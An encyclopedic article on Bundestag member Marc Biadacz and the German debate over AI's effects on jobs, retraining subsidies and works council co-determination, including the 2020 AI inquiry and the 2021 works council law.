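# Marc Biadacz on Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work

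## Marc Biadacz and the Bundestag inquiry into AI and work

Marc Biadacz, born in Böblingen in 1979, is a Christian Democratic (CDU) member of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. He has held the seat for Böblingen, a district next to Stuttgart in the state of Baden-Württemberg, since October 2017. He works mainly on labour and social policy. His involvement with artificial intelligence has been mostly through the Bundestag's inquiry into AI, which reported in October 2020. He sat in its working group on work, education and research.

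Members of the Bundestag do most of their detailed work in committees, and each parliamentary group prepares that work in its own working groups. Biadacz chairs the working group on labour and social affairs of the CDU/CSU group, which joins the CDU with its Bavarian sister party. The letterhead of *Rundschreiben zum Abschlussbericht der Kommission zur Sozialstaatsreform* (Biadacz, Aumer and Reichel, 2026), sent to the whole group on 30 January 2026, carries that title. A news item from August 2026, *Union fordert von Bas konkrete Sozialreformen* (2026), instead describes him as the group's labour-policy spokesman (*arbeitspolitischer Sprecher*). The two titles very likely describe the same job, but only the chairmanship appears in a document from the group itself. The Bundestag's official biography, *Marc Biadacz* (2026), lists him as the member for constituency 260 in the current parliament,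 which began in 2025.

He came to the chairmanship from a similar post, leading the CDU/CSU group's members on the labour committee. *Skilled labour immigration is crucial to secure our economic prosperity*, the English page for an undated interview by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU, gives his title as chairman of the CDU/CSU group in the labour committee. *Office of Parliamentary member Marc Biadacz, MdB*, a profile of his office on a job board, lists that post and a seat on the digital committee as his most recent work before the current parliament.

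Biadacz's seat on the digital committee was his only office after 2020 that regularly involved AI. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists him as a full member on 15 November 2023. The papers for that meeting include a government report on the *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft*, the labour ministry's think tank on digital work, so the committee dealt with his two fields together. His membership does not show what he thought of the report.

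### How the inquiry worked

An Enquete Commission is a Bundestag inquiry in which equal numbers of members of parliament and outside experts work together to recommend policy. It advises parliament, not the government. In a discussion published in 2019 by FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, a speaker contrasted it with two government-side bodies then working on AI, the Digital Council at the Chancellery and the Data Ethics Commission. An Enquete Commission's recommendations are not binding, and a member who helped write one can still vote against a bill that would implement it.

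The Enquete Commission on AI had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who both sat on it, count 94 sittings of the full commission and its smaller groups. The brief was wide, so the commission split into six project groups: economy; state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and media. Each group wrote its own part of the final report, with its own recommendations. A general opening part covers topics common to all six, such as access to data, discrimination, the law and ethics.

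The resulting report runs to about 800 pages, and the Bundestag published it on 28 October 2020 as printed paper 19/23700. Alongside the joint positions, it contains 71 signed statements in which members dissent from the majority (*Sondervoten*) and 6 replies to them. In a press statement the same day, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, Röspel (2020) said that the 38 participants had debated, analysed and sometimes also quarrelled.

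The commission used "AI system" to mean a learning system that people configure at the start and that then adapts its own workings through data. It considered only "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use in 2020 or ones whose use seemed realistic within a few years. It held that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities and thought such a development very unlikely in the short or medium term. This was two years before ChatGPT, so any position taken in the inquiry, whoever held it, concerns the AI of 2020 and its expected near successors, including positions on jobs.

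### The project group and its majority

René Röspel of the Social Democrats (SPD) chaired the project group on work, education and research, which met from October 2019 to June 2020. The fullest membership record is the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), which lists the members of all six project groups as of 12 June 2020. For this group, it lists Biadacz under CDU/CSU with his fellow members of parliament Jana Schimke and Andreas Steier and the experts Susanne Dehmel and Antonio Krüger. Experts are listed under the parliamentary group on whose side they sat.

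Most of the CDU/CSU names in the table appear twice, once in each half of the inquiry, but Biadacz's appears only under work. He may have been one of the 19 parliamentary members of the full commission or a substitute who came in for this subject; the table does not show which. A list from the last month of the group's work also does not show when he joined.

The group finished a summary of its provisional results on 7 September 2020. The commission published short versions for work, mobility and media on 25 September, as Röspel (2020) announced in *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI*. The final report followed a month later. According to a note on the first page of the summary on work, which the Bundestag hosts, the text reflects the position of the majority of the group's members, and dissenting statements would come only with the final report.

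The seat numbers allow a rough check on who that majority could have been. The table has 13 full members:

| Listed under | Full members |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 5 |
| SPD | 3 |
| AfD | 2 |
| FDP | 1 |
| Die Linke | 1 |
| Greens | 1 |

If each of the 13 full members had one vote, a majority required seven. The CDU/CSU side had five members, and the AfD, the party furthest to the right, had two. The SPD, FDP, Die Linke and Greens had six between them, one short of a majority. Any majority without the CDU/CSU side would therefore have needed the AfD, so at least one of the five CDU/CSU-side members probably supported most of the group's recommendations.

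This proves very little about Biadacz himself. The recommendation needed only one supporter among the five to pass, and that could have been Dehmel or Krüger, who were experts, not politicians. The CDU/CSU and SPD were also governing together in 2020, and members of governing parties often accept wording they would not have chosen.

### What can count as his position

A recommendation from the summary or the final report therefore represents the majority's view. It can be attributed to Biadacz only if he spoke for it, wrote it or signed it. Similarly, a motion or position paper of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group represents the group's view. His membership of the parliamentary group is weak evidence of his own view, for the same reason as his membership of the project group.

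The 71 dissenting statements are the most likely source of firmer evidence about Biadacz's views, because each carries signatures. It is not established which of them he signed, if any. A signature ties him to a text, but a missing signature does not show that he agreed with the majority, since a member can dislike a recommendation without signing a dissent.

In November 2020 Lothar Schröder and Röspel published a selection of passages from the final report for trade unionists. The passages are quoted word for word, with page references, so they are good evidence of what the commission jointly held. But readers should be wary of relying on the selection in place of the full report. Schröder had sat on the board of the services union ver.di until September 2019, and he and Röspel chose passages for their use to unions and, as they openly state, according to Schröder's personal preferences.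 A reader who knew only this selection would learn a lot about what pleased the union side but little about what the Christian Democrats had resisted.

Schröder also marked the report against 21 ver.di demands and found 15 met, four partly met and two not met. This is weak evidence that the CDU/CSU members had moved a long way towards the unions, because the score is one union expert's judgement and several of the 15 are demands that few politicians of any party would oppose, such as requiring firms to make it clear when a customer is dealing with a chatbot.

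News coverage turns up no statement by Biadacz on AI and employment, but he may have made one elsewhere, since his plenary speeches and the older material on his website are likelier places for it. In *Mutige Reformen um Deutschland nach vorne zu bringen*, a letter to constituents before Easter, Biadacz (2026) addressed other parts of labour policy. He asked for more flexible working hours, better incentives to take up work and faster procedures for skilled immigration. He presented these as the way to secure growth and jobs, alongside a welfare state that supports people but also makes demands of them. He does not include automation among the threats to employment he describes in that passage.

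The January circular comes a little closer, though it does not mention AI. Biadacz and colleagues welcomed 26 recommendations from a commission on welfare reform and called for merging several tax-funded benefits, including housing benefit and basic income support, into one system under one law. They wanted a single digital portal for claimants and, wherever possible, flat-rate benefits that the authorities pay out automatically. They also wanted staff in the benefit offices to spend less time on paperwork and more with people.

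Still, the circular overlaps with the inquiry's work. In 2020 the project group's majority wrote that AI in public administration should primarily improve quality, not replace staff, and that offices should put freed capacity into understaffed departments and advice. The circular's three signatories made the same point about staff time in 2026, but they also expected administrative costs to fall enormously in the long run, which the majority had not stressed. It is hard to see how costs could fall that far without fewer people doing the work, though the circular does not mention staff numbers. At most, this suggests that Biadacz is comfortable with automating routine office work in the public sector. It is weak evidence of his views on AI in private firms.

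### Works councils, co-determination and social partnership

In its 2020 summary, the project group argued that parliament cannot foresee every question AI will raise at work, because the technology changes too quickly and its uses vary too much. It said legislators should concentrate on the general framework and enable others to shape the details. In Germany, those others are mostly works councils, unions and employers, and their role is essential to understanding the debate Biadacz took part in.

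A works council (*Betriebsrat*) is an elected body that represents a workplace's employees in dealings with their employer. Employees may elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but they are not legally required to, and many small firms have none. The council is separate from the unions. Its members do not have to belong to a union, and the council may not call a strike.

A works council's power comes from co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*), the employees' legal right to share in certain decisions. On some matters the employer only has to inform or consult the council, but on others it needs the council's agreement, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires this agreement for technology that can monitor employees. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from the textile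 employers' association in south-western Germany, applies the rule to every AI system that makes such monitoring even theoretically possible, and concludes that introducing AI usually requires the works council's consent. An employers' association has no reason to exaggerate the rights of works councils, so this reading deserves some weight. However, the paper also cites a Hamburg labour court that found no co-determination right where employees used ChatGPT through private accounts.

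Few works council members are experts on machine learning, so having the right does not mean they know how to use it. The discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (2023) describes how employee representatives cope by exchanging experience with other works councils, negotiating from checklists and agreeing to pilot projects before a full introduction.

Social partnership is the practice by which unions and employers settle working conditions between themselves. They negotiate collective agreements on pay and hours, usually for a whole industry and region, without government involvement. The law sets limits on what they can agree, such as a minimum wage and a maximum working day. Works councils operate within a single workplace and generally may not make their own agreements on pay that a collective agreement normally covers. Politicians in all the parties of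 the German centre often praise social partnership. In an argument about AI, that praise can support either strengthening unions and works councils or leaving the matter to unions and employers without passing a new law.

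## Job losses, changed jobs and continuing education

Biadacz's most direct contribution to a discussion of AI at work was a short exchange in the digital committee on 15 November 2023 about how the labour ministry was organised. Ana Dujić, who headed the ministry's think tank on digital work, reported to the committee, and each parliamentary group had three minutes to question her. According to the Bundestag record, Biadacz said he had followed the think tank since visiting it in 2018, the year it was founded. He believed the ministry had dissolved it in 2022 and then set it up again, and he asked what had changed and what its priorities were now.

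Dujić corrected him, saying that the ministry had turned the think tank into a full department that could draft laws, and that its work now ranged from a bill on employees' data to the use of AI in the labour and welfare offices. Biadacz replied that this sounded like a big *Wasserkopf*, a German word for a bloated bureaucracy. He asked whether her staff were still agile and getting the good results everyone was waiting for. She said they were, and that there was no *Wasserkopf* at all.

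Biadacz did not ask whether AI would destroy jobs. Maximilian Mordhorst of the liberal FDP raised the subject a few minutes later, and Dujić answered that many occupations would change but that the number of jobs would probably rise. Mordhorst welcomed the answer because he believed every technological advance since industrialisation had had the same result. It is unclear whether Biadacz shares that optimism. His own exchange suggests that he judged the think tank mainly by its efficiency, but three minutes at the end of a rearranged agenda is limited evidence. It is also unclear who he thinks should pay for retraining. The debates on the training laws of 2018, 2020 and 2023 are the most likely place to find an answer.

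Two months later, in January 2024, his parliamentary group, the CDU/CSU, sent the government a list of 39 written questions titled *Künstliche Intelligenz und die Zukunft der Arbeit*. The group asked directly whether AI would raise or lower the number of jobs covered by social insurance over the next ten years, and in which sectors it would destroy more jobs than it created, leave the number roughly level, or add to it. It also asked what training the government offered to people in work, to people outside the labour market and especially to the long-term unemployed.

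Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt signed for the group, and Biadacz's name does not appear. He sat on both the labour and the digital committee at the time, so he may have helped with the drafting. Several of the questions, such as those about the budget of the ministry's AI observatory and the number of projects it had carried out, follow from the position he had taken in November. But the CDU/CSU was then in opposition, and opposition groups use such lists to put pressure on a government. The group expressed its own view more clearly in the preamble, where it called for investment in training now because technology was changing faster than education policy.

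### The project group's reasoning on jobs

The project group's majority had addressed the same question in 2020. According to the summary published by the Bundestag, it began by saying that earlier waves of automation had not caused large net losses of employment, because new jobs had always more than made up for the lost ones. But employment had shifted greatly between fields of work, and the new jobs had made different demands on people.

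The majority acknowledged that its analogy might not hold, because early studies suggested that AI would affect different tasks than earlier machines had, in particular cognitive work, which had been fairly resistant to automation. If so, job growth might not make up for the losses this time. The majority thought that some occupations could suddenly lose jobs while employers in others could not find skilled staff.

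It was also concerned about the jobs that remain. AI can take over a worker's tasks (displacement) or help the worker do them (augmentation), and the majority expected some of each. It hoped that AI would reduce dangerous, heavy and repetitive work. But it thought a system that assists people could easily become one that makes decisions for them, which can bring more intense work, tighter control and less regard for experience.

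The majority had little data to work with. In 2020 only 6 percent of German firms had introduced AI, and another 22 percent were testing it or planning to. The majority therefore asked for research programmes on how AI affects the labour market, and for trade associations, unions and research institutes to monitor these effects together in each sector. It admitted that it had only begun to discuss the future of social insurance and suggested that another body take up the subject. The CDU/CSU group raised the subject again in 2024, when it asked how the government would adapt social insurance for people whose jobs AI threatens or changes.

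The historical part of the reasoning depends on total employment, and totals don't show how many jobs were lost and gained. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Arbeit und Soziales, Hubertus Heil, zum Qualifizierungschancengesetz*, a speech given when the Bundestag debated the first of the training laws, Heil (2018), the SPD labour minister of the time, expected Germany to lose 1.3 million jobs by 2025 and gain 2.1 million. Despite the net gain of 800,000 jobs, the holders of 1.3 million jobs would still need another one, and nothing in the forecast guarantees that they could do the new work.

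The doubt about cognitive work looks better founded now than it did in 2020. The commission assumed that AI would not come near human ability any time soon, and programming is a good test of that assumption because it is skilled cognitive work that earlier automation had mostly spared. Karsten Wildberger, the CDU's digital minister, has since told the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* that AI can program "incredibly well" and will replace many programming jobs, and that call-centre staff are also directly at risk, according to Basic Tutorials' *Digital Minister Wildberger*.

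Heil's successor as labour minister, Bärbel Bas, also of the SPD, told a digital conference in 2026 that AI would restructure jobs more than eliminate them, the trade magazine handwerk.com reported in *Ministerin Bas* (2026). She wanted regulation, continuing education and taxes on the profits from AI, and she described the differences within the coalition over how to handle it as "insane". As his group's lead member on labour policy, Biadacz deals with both sides of the disagreement between Bas and her cabinet colleague Wildberger, but neither minister's view should be taken as his.

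Ministers' forecasts are also weak evidence compared with employment data. In October 2026 the IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, found no general fall in employment from AI but a growing negative effect on younger workers. This finding fits the majority's worry better than its historical analogy. Total employment can hold steady while certain occupations become harder to enter, and people who never get a first job are not counted in any dismissal figures. The sector-based survey in the majority's monitoring plan could also easily miss a change that affects one age group across many sectors.

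### Who should train whom, and at whose cost

The Christian Democrats' answer to changing work was continuing education. They set out their approach most fully in *Weiterbildung ist die nachhaltige Gesellschaftspolitik des 21. Jahrhunderts*, which an internal CDU/CSU working party on the subject completed in August 2019, shortly before the Enquete Commission's project group began its work. The paper does not list the working party's members, so it is unclear whether Biadacz was one of them.

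The group regarded technological progress as basically good and expected it to transform many jobs within a few years. It was little concerned about mass unemployment. Its main fear was a shortage of skilled workers, which gaps in training would make worse. It wanted people to train before they got into difficulty rather than receive public help afterwards.

About half of the workforce did not regularly take part in continuing education, according to the group. It blamed this partly on the size of firms, because a small company may have too few people in one occupation to run courses for them. The difficulty of choosing a course was another obstacle, because Germany had roughly 22,000 training providers and neither workers nor employers could easily tell what a provider's certificate was worth.

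On costs, the group treated the firm as the most important place for training and did not want the state to displace company courses. Where a worker needed training beyond what the firm offered, the group held that employer and employee shared the responsibility. The state would help with tax relief and with larger grants for people taking advanced vocational qualifications. The group also wanted accounts for learning time and money that workers could take from one employer to the next.

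The group argued that people without a school certificate or vocational training should have a right to a second chance, and it thought many of them would learn better on the job than in a classroom. For older people, it proposed ways to stay in work or training on reduced hours.

The most ambitious idea was MILLA, a national online platform that a CDU party conference had adopted unanimously. It would offer every citizen free courses, both new and existing, including in-person courses. Users would earn points for completing courses and could exchange the points for rewards. The state would pay providers according to the quality of the course, how many people finished it, what they learned and how they rated it. The risk is that a provider can raise completion rates and ratings by making a course easier. The group's safeguard was independent quality checks.

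The project group's majority made similar proposals in 2020. It wanted employers to pay for training that met the firm's needs, and public programmes to serve people whatever their current job. It gave priority to low-skilled and older workers and proposed a single platform for finding and enrolling in training. It also wanted the whole population to have access to basic knowledge about AI, including its risks, perhaps through an online platform. The overlap with the CDU/CSU paper may explain why the parties disagreed less about training than about co-determination. However, the majority also wanted works councils to be able to initiate training, which the CDU/CSU paper does not propose.

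### Retraining a clerk

Three laws built the present system of training subsidies. The 2018 law widened the support the Federal Employment Agency could give to people with jobs. In 2020 the Bundestag added an incentive to train people during short-time work, the German scheme in which a firm cuts hours and the agency replaces part of the lost pay. Employers would get back social insurance contributions if they used the idle hours for training, according to the committee report on the bill (Bundestag, 2020).

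The third law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Aus- und Weiterbildungsförderung* (2023), simplified the subsidies. According to the SPD's Planungsgruppe (2023), in *Politischer Bericht vom 20. Juni 2023*, it set fixed rates, opened the subsidies in principle to all firms, and applied the same firm-size classes to course costs and wages. In its own resolution, the CDU/CSU (2023) agreed that the world of work faced fundamental change and that employers and workers needed to be prepared for it.

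Suppose AI now does most of the invoice processing at a firm with 200 employees. The firm wants to retrain a 38-year-old clerk, who finished her vocational training long ago, to work in purchasing. The full-time course takes four months and costs €8,000, and her gross wages during it come to €12,800 (€3,200 a month). The course must last more than 120 hours and teach skills beyond the firm's immediate needs, and the agency must have approved both the course and the provider.

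In a firm of this size, the agency pays half the cost of the course and half of the clerk's wages under section 82 of the third book of the Social Code. The 2023 law introduced these rates from April 2024. The clerk keeps her full pay. The table shows the split for the same course in smaller and larger firms, excluding the employer's social insurance contributions.

| Employees in the firm | Agency's share of course costs | Agency's share of wages | Agency pays | Firm pays |
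|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 100% | 75% | €17,600 | €3,200 |
| 50 to 499 | 50% | 50% | €10,400 | €10,400 |
| 500 or more | 25% | 25% | €5,200 | €15,600 |

If the clerk were 45 or older, the agency could pay the whole €8,000 for the course. If she had no vocational qualification and were training for one, it could pay for the whole course and up to 100% of her wages. So the law already gives older and low-skilled workers the priority that both the project group and the CDU/CSU wanted.

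The 2023 law also created a second form of support, the *Qualifizierungsgeld*, for firms where structural change threatens many jobs at once. The union federation DGB explained in *Neuerungen bei der Weiterbildungsförderung für Beschäftigte und der Berufsausbildung junger Menschen* (2023) that a firm could use it under an agreement with its works council. The agency then replaces 60 percent of the net pay a worker loses through training, or 67 percent for a worker with children, and the employer pays for the course. In a firm with fewer than 250 employees, at least a tenth of the workforce must need retraining. The firm in the example would have to retrain 20 people, so it could not use this money for one clerk.

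### The limits of retraining

Economists close to employers objected to the subsidies even before the first law passed. The German Economic Institute's information service, iwd, noted in *Weiterbildung* (2018) that firms had spent about €33.5 billion on training in 2016 without the new programme. Wider subsidies might therefore cost the state more without any noticeable effect. The institute preferred advice and training aimed at unskilled and semi-skilled workers. The clerk's employer might well have spent the full €20,800 anyway, in which case the agency's €10,400 would have bought no extra training.

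In a Federal Employment Agency presentation to training providers in October 2019, Eberle reported that the number of workers starting training with a wage subsidy had risen from 3,422 to 7,568 in a year, and attributed the increase to wider eligibility rules. These early figures show that firms wanted the money, but not how many would have trained the same people without it or whether those people later kept their jobs.

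Choosing the new occupation is a harder problem for retraining as an answer to AI. The clerk moves into purchasing because her firm needs buyers today, but AI may take over much of that work as well. For example, in 2019 the CDU/CSU group wanted special digital schools, modelled on music schools, where people would learn programming and computer science. A few years later, a CDU minister counted programmers among the workers most at risk.

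The group's proposals partly address this problem. It wanted short modules that people could combine over time, so that someone who chose the wrong training would lose months rather than years, and it strongly emphasized teaching people how to learn. It also hoped that a complete map of training routes would reveal future skill gaps early. Modules do reduce that loss of time, but they work only if employers still have jobs for people who can learn quickly. The group offered little for the case in which AI learns the new tasks faster than workers do.

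The subsidies also do not reach many of the people covered by the IAB's findings. Section 82 supports workers who have an employer, and those with a vocational qualification must normally have held it for at least two years. It does not cover a graduate whom no firm hires because AI now does the work of beginners. She can ask the agency for support as a jobseeker, but she lacks experience, which a course cannot easily replace.

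Biadacz's published remarks deal more with the other half of the mismatch, the jobs that employers cannot fill. In his interview with KAS, the Adenauer Foundation, he called for more efficient administration so that Germany could compete for skilled workers from abroad. Immigration can fill a vacancy faster than retraining can, but it does not help the clerk. The two policies are compatible, and his parliamentary group supported both, so his emphasis on immigration does not show that he opposes public money for retraining.

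## Works councils, unions and employers

Biadacz's closest known remarks on this subject come from a dispute about working hours. On 17 October 2025 the Bundestag debated a motion by the left-wing party Die Linke to keep the eight-hour day and cap the working week at 40 hours. The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD wanted to allow a weekly limit instead of the daily one. Anne Zerr, speaking for Die Linke, also called for stronger co-determination rights, so that employees and their representatives could shape working hours.

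Biadacz responded with a short intervention, recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 35. Sitzung* (2025). He told Zerr that a weekly limit would give employees, employers and unions a chance to make hours more flexible. He said he came from a working-class family and his parents had worked on the assembly line at Mercedes-Benz. It had mattered to them, he said, that the unions won many of their demands, but also that employers could create jobs. Zerr answered that this was flexibility for employers and repeated her call for stronger co-determination.

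This is the usual language of social partnership, in which unions and employers have a common interest in jobs. But according to Zerr, the unions wanted to keep the eight-hour day, so Biadacz was offering them a freedom they had not asked for. He did not respond to her point about co-determination, and neither of them mentioned AI.

I think Biadacz's position on working hours is only weak evidence that he would also leave AI to unions and employers. Loosening a legal limit on hours gives the two sides more to negotiate about, whereas unions want new rights over AI because they fear that employers will otherwise introduce it without negotiating. There is no known statement by Biadacz on works councils and AI, and it is unclear whether he spoke when the Bundestag debated the works council law of 2021.

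### What the project group wanted

The project group's majority proposed new rights over AI. According to the summary on the Bundestag's website, it started from the premise that a learning system keeps changing after a firm buys it. For example, a works council might approve a program that plans shifts, and a year later the program, having learned from new data, might begin to schedule shorter gaps between them. If the council's say ended with the purchase, it could do nothing about the change.

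The majority therefore wanted employees and their representatives to help configure an AI system and define its purpose, and to have an equally effective say in its evaluation, operation and further development. It also wanted them to have rights of co-determination and initiative over training. A right of initiative would let a works council propose its own plan instead of waiting for the employer's.

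The wording is softer on the amount and pace of work that result from working with a machine. The majority asked only that employees have influence over these, and an employer might claim to meet that request just by listening.

Works councils would also need help to judge the technology. The majority wanted them to have easy access to outside experts, paid for by employers or the state, and suggested that the government consider expanding publicly funded advice centres. It also favoured certificates and audits from neutral third parties, which would spare each council from inspecting systems itself.

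The majority wanted humans to keep making personnel decisions. It said employers should not feed their systems data that people cannot deliberately control, which would presumably rule out scoring applicants on vocal tremors. It also wanted employers to tell the people affected what the system is for and how it uses their data. The majority did not think every area of law needed rewriting. It reported the view of one expert, Sascha Stowasser, that existing occupational safety law was sufficient for AI, although technical rules for devices such as smartwatches needed updating.

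It is not established whether any CDU/CSU member dissented from these proposals in the final report, or whether Biadacz signed such a dissent.

Lothar Schröder, one participant, judged that the report met 15 of ver.di's 21 demands, but his scorecard does not settle this. In Schröder and Röspel (2020), the reader he compiled with Röspel, he gave the report full marks on two demands about works councils: that firms involve employees' representatives as early as possible, and that works councils receive support and advice. Neither demand includes a right to refuse anything, and none of the 21 mentions a new right of co-determination.

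He gave lower marks on several specific entitlements, finding only partial agreement on a legal right to lifelong training and on a separate data protection law for employees, and none on state-supported part-time work for training. He was also generous in places. For example, he marked the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys as met, although no commission can bring that about.

### The works council law of 2021

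The Bundestag passed the *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*, the works council modernisation act, on 21 May 2021, seven months after the commission's final report and under the same coalition. The law amended the Works Constitution Act on four matters that the project group had also discussed.

| Matter | Project group's majority (2020) | Law since June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A say from the definition of the system's purpose to its further development | Employer must inform and consult the works council when planning to use AI |
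| Experts | Easy access, with the employer or the state paying | The need for an expert on AI counts as given, and the employer pays |
| Selecting staff | Humans keep deciding | Existing rights over selection guidelines also apply when AI helps to draw them up |
| Training | A right of co-determination and initiative | Either side may call in a conciliation board to mediate |

A works council normally has to show that it needs an expert, and the employer can dispute this. When the council has to assess AI, the law now treats the need as given. The two sides must still agree on who the expert is, what the expert will do and what it will cost, so an employer can still delay the process. They may also agree on a permanent expert, which avoids repeating the negotiation for every new system.

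The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2021) conceded in the reasons for its bill that works councils' rights were not sufficient when they tried to agree on specific training measures with an employer, but its remedy was modest. The Bundestag's account of the bill describes the conciliation board's role as mediation, and under section 96 of the amended act the board must try to bring about an agreement but cannot impose one. The board could rule only if both sides had agreed to let it, which a reluctant employer has little reason to do. If the employer still refuses after the mediation, the council has no further step under this section.

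This is the clearest difference between the law and the project group's proposal. Under full co-determination, the board could have made an employer accept training it did not want.

An older rule partly fills the gap. Under section 97, a works council has co-determination over training if the employer's own measures change employees' work so much that their skills no longer suffice. In that case the board can make a binding decision. If the clerk whose invoices AI now processes stays in a changed job, checking the system's output, the works council could probably force the firm to train her. It would have a weaker case for training her for a change the firm had not yet planned. The CDU/CSU group had called for this kind of early training in 2019.

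Neither unions nor the digital industry thought the law went far enough, but they wanted different changes. The DGB (2021) welcomed the rules on AI and outside experts as a first step, but complained that the cabinet had weakened the labour ministry's draft. Bitkom (2021), the digital industry association, approved of updating procedures that dated from the 1970s, but said the law was incomplete and missed the chance to make co-determination fit for digital work.

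Two SPD members of the Enquete Commission, Kolbe and Röspel (2021), also regarded the law as a beginning, describing it in *Betriebsräte* as "first steps" towards stronger works councils. Daniela Kolbe had chaired the commission. The statement shows how the SPD wanted to read the compromise, but it is not evidence of the view of the party's coalition partners.

### An example: software that ranks applicants

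Suppose a manufacturer with 600 employees wants to buy software that ranks job applications. When 400 people apply for ten posts, the software shows a recruiter the 40 highest-ranked applications.

Under section 90, the employer must inform the works council about the software during planning, supply the necessary documents and discuss the plan while the council's suggestions can still affect it. The council can ask which data the vendor used to train the software, what raises or lowers an applicant's rank and what the recruiter sees.

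The employer may not know the answers, because vendors often keep the details of their models secret. An expert could then test the software without seeing the model, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age. If the software ranks the two applications in a pair differently, the council has found a problem.

The EU's AI Act adds a further duty for employers. Once the relevant rules apply, they must inform employees' representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, a category that includes most recruitment software. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide to works agreements on AI, covers the act alongside labour and data protection law.

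In a firm with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand guidelines for selecting staff, and the conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. The council could ask, for instance, for a rule that years spent caring for a child must not count against an applicant. In a firm with 200 employees, the council could not demand guidelines, but the employer would need its consent to introduce any.

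It is less clear whether the ranking itself is a guideline. The employer could argue that the software only sorts applications and leaves the choice to the recruiter. The works council could reply that a fixed weighting of qualifications, applied to every applicant, functions as a guideline whatever the firm calls it. The 2021 amendment does not fully settle this, because it refers to AI used to draw up guidelines, and here the AI applies criteria to individual applicants.

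The council's strongest power comes from section 87, which requires its consent for technology that can monitor employees. The software ranks applicants from outside the company, but it probably also records how quickly recruiters work and how often they depart from the ranking. Südwesttextil interprets section 87 as requiring consent even if monitoring is only possible, so the council can probably hold up the software until it reaches an agreement with the employer or the conciliation board decides.

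The board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and an impartial chair, can override this veto and will often approve the system with conditions. Still, delay hurts the employer, so the council can use it to bargain for fairer treatment of applicants, even though the rule exists to protect the recruiters.

Once the software is running, the employer needs the works council's consent for each hire and must show the council all the applications, including those the software ranked low. The council has a week to refuse and can do so only on grounds listed in the law, such as a breach of the selection guidelines. A low ranking is not in itself a ground for refusal, and a refusal would not get a rejected applicant the job. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a labour court to override it.

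The project group's demand that humans keep making the decisions is the hardest to enforce here. European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The firm will point out that its recruiter makes the final choice, but she chooses among 40 people, and in practice the software has turned down the other 360. Requiring a human decision protects those 360 only if someone also reviews the applicants below the cut-off, or at least a sample of them.

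### Stronger rights or faster procedures

Unions want works councils to have more power over such systems. In February 2026 a special issue of the DGB newsletter *einblick* called for clear new rules on AI, including on co-determination. DGB chair Yasmin Fahimi said that AI had arrived in German workplaces but that its introduction often remained problematic. The newsletter also acknowledged that reliable studies of the effects on employees and firms were rare, so the case for any specific new right relies more on experience than on such studies.

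The metalworkers' union IG Metall treats AI at work as a question of power. *KI im Betrieb* (Gerst, 2026), a talk for the union side in Bremen, is subtitled "power and co-determination". The union does not oppose the technology, and its guide for works councils, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, describes AI as necessary to strengthen German industry and as a possible basis for skilled jobs.

The two sides argued most directly at a hearing of the Bundestag's labour committee on 18 September 2023, on three motions by Die Linke. One called for binding co-determination over the introduction and use of AI and over all vocational training. In the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 53. Sitzung* (2023), Ralf Scholten, who advises works councils, said they reached their limits with AI "from the first second", and compared talking to a firm's head of IT with talking to someone who spoke Swedish. In one project,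 he said, they were still working out what an agreement on AI should cover.

Scholten's evidence supports better training for works councils more clearly than it supports new powers. A council that does not understand a system gains little from the right to veto it. Isabel Eder of the DGB made the stronger argument for binding rights. She said that employers usually involved works councils too late, when only the last step of a change remained, and that an enforceable right would make employers talk earlier. On this view, the conciliation board matters mainly because employers would negotiate to avoid it.

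Eder also cited studies by the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation that found workplaces with works councils to be more innovative. This would counter the claim that works councils slow down technology, but successful firms may be more likely to have works councils in the first place. The finding also concerns the rights works councils already have.

Employers replied that these rights were enough. Oliver Stettes of the German Economic Institute said that surveys by his institute and by the Böckler Foundation found both managers and works councils largely satisfied with how they worked together. This is the employers' best evidence, because the surveys come from both camps and agree. His argument on training was less convincing. He saw no need for a stronger right because firms already invested heavily in training, and those with works councils trained more. But firms with works councils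 may train more because the councils push them to.

Gesamtmetall, the employers' federation for the metal and electrical industry, wanted to change the law in the opposite direction. Its representative Regine Klingberg proposed speeding up co-determination under section 87, possibly with deadlines. She said the Federal Labour Court had stretched the rule on monitoring far beyond its original purpose, and suggested limiting the rule to cases where a digital system is first introduced or substantially changed.

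Klingberg's proposal conflicts with the project group's. Suppose the vendor of the ranking software replaces the underlying model after six months. The screens look the same, but different applicants now reach the top 40. The majority in 2020 wanted employees' representatives to have a say in this kind of further development. Under Klingberg's proposal, their say would depend on whether the update counted as substantial, and the employer would have a strong interest in saying that it did not. But vendors now update models so often that a fresh negotiation for each version would be unworkable. An agreement could address much of both sides' concern by requiring the firm to repeat a fairness test after every update and reopen talks only if the results had shifted.

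The hearing also produced some evidence on delay. Kai-Uwe Hemmerich chairs a works council at a chemical firm in Frankfurt with just under 1,000 employees. His council was entitled to three full-time members but had used four and a half, and it still sometimes told the employer to wait its turn. He said ordinary personnel software, without any AI, was enough to cause this. Employers can fairly cite the delay as a drawback of co-determination. But under a deadline, his colleagues would have to approve or reject systems they had not had time to examine, and a cautious council might reject more of them.

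Hemmerich did not want more power over business decisions either. His firm was cutting 250 jobs, and a binding right would have forced his council to vote on the cuts. He thought his role was to secure a good settlement for the people affected. This is a serious objection to co-determination over redundancies, including any that follow from AI, but a much weaker one to co-determination over how an AI system affects the people who remain.

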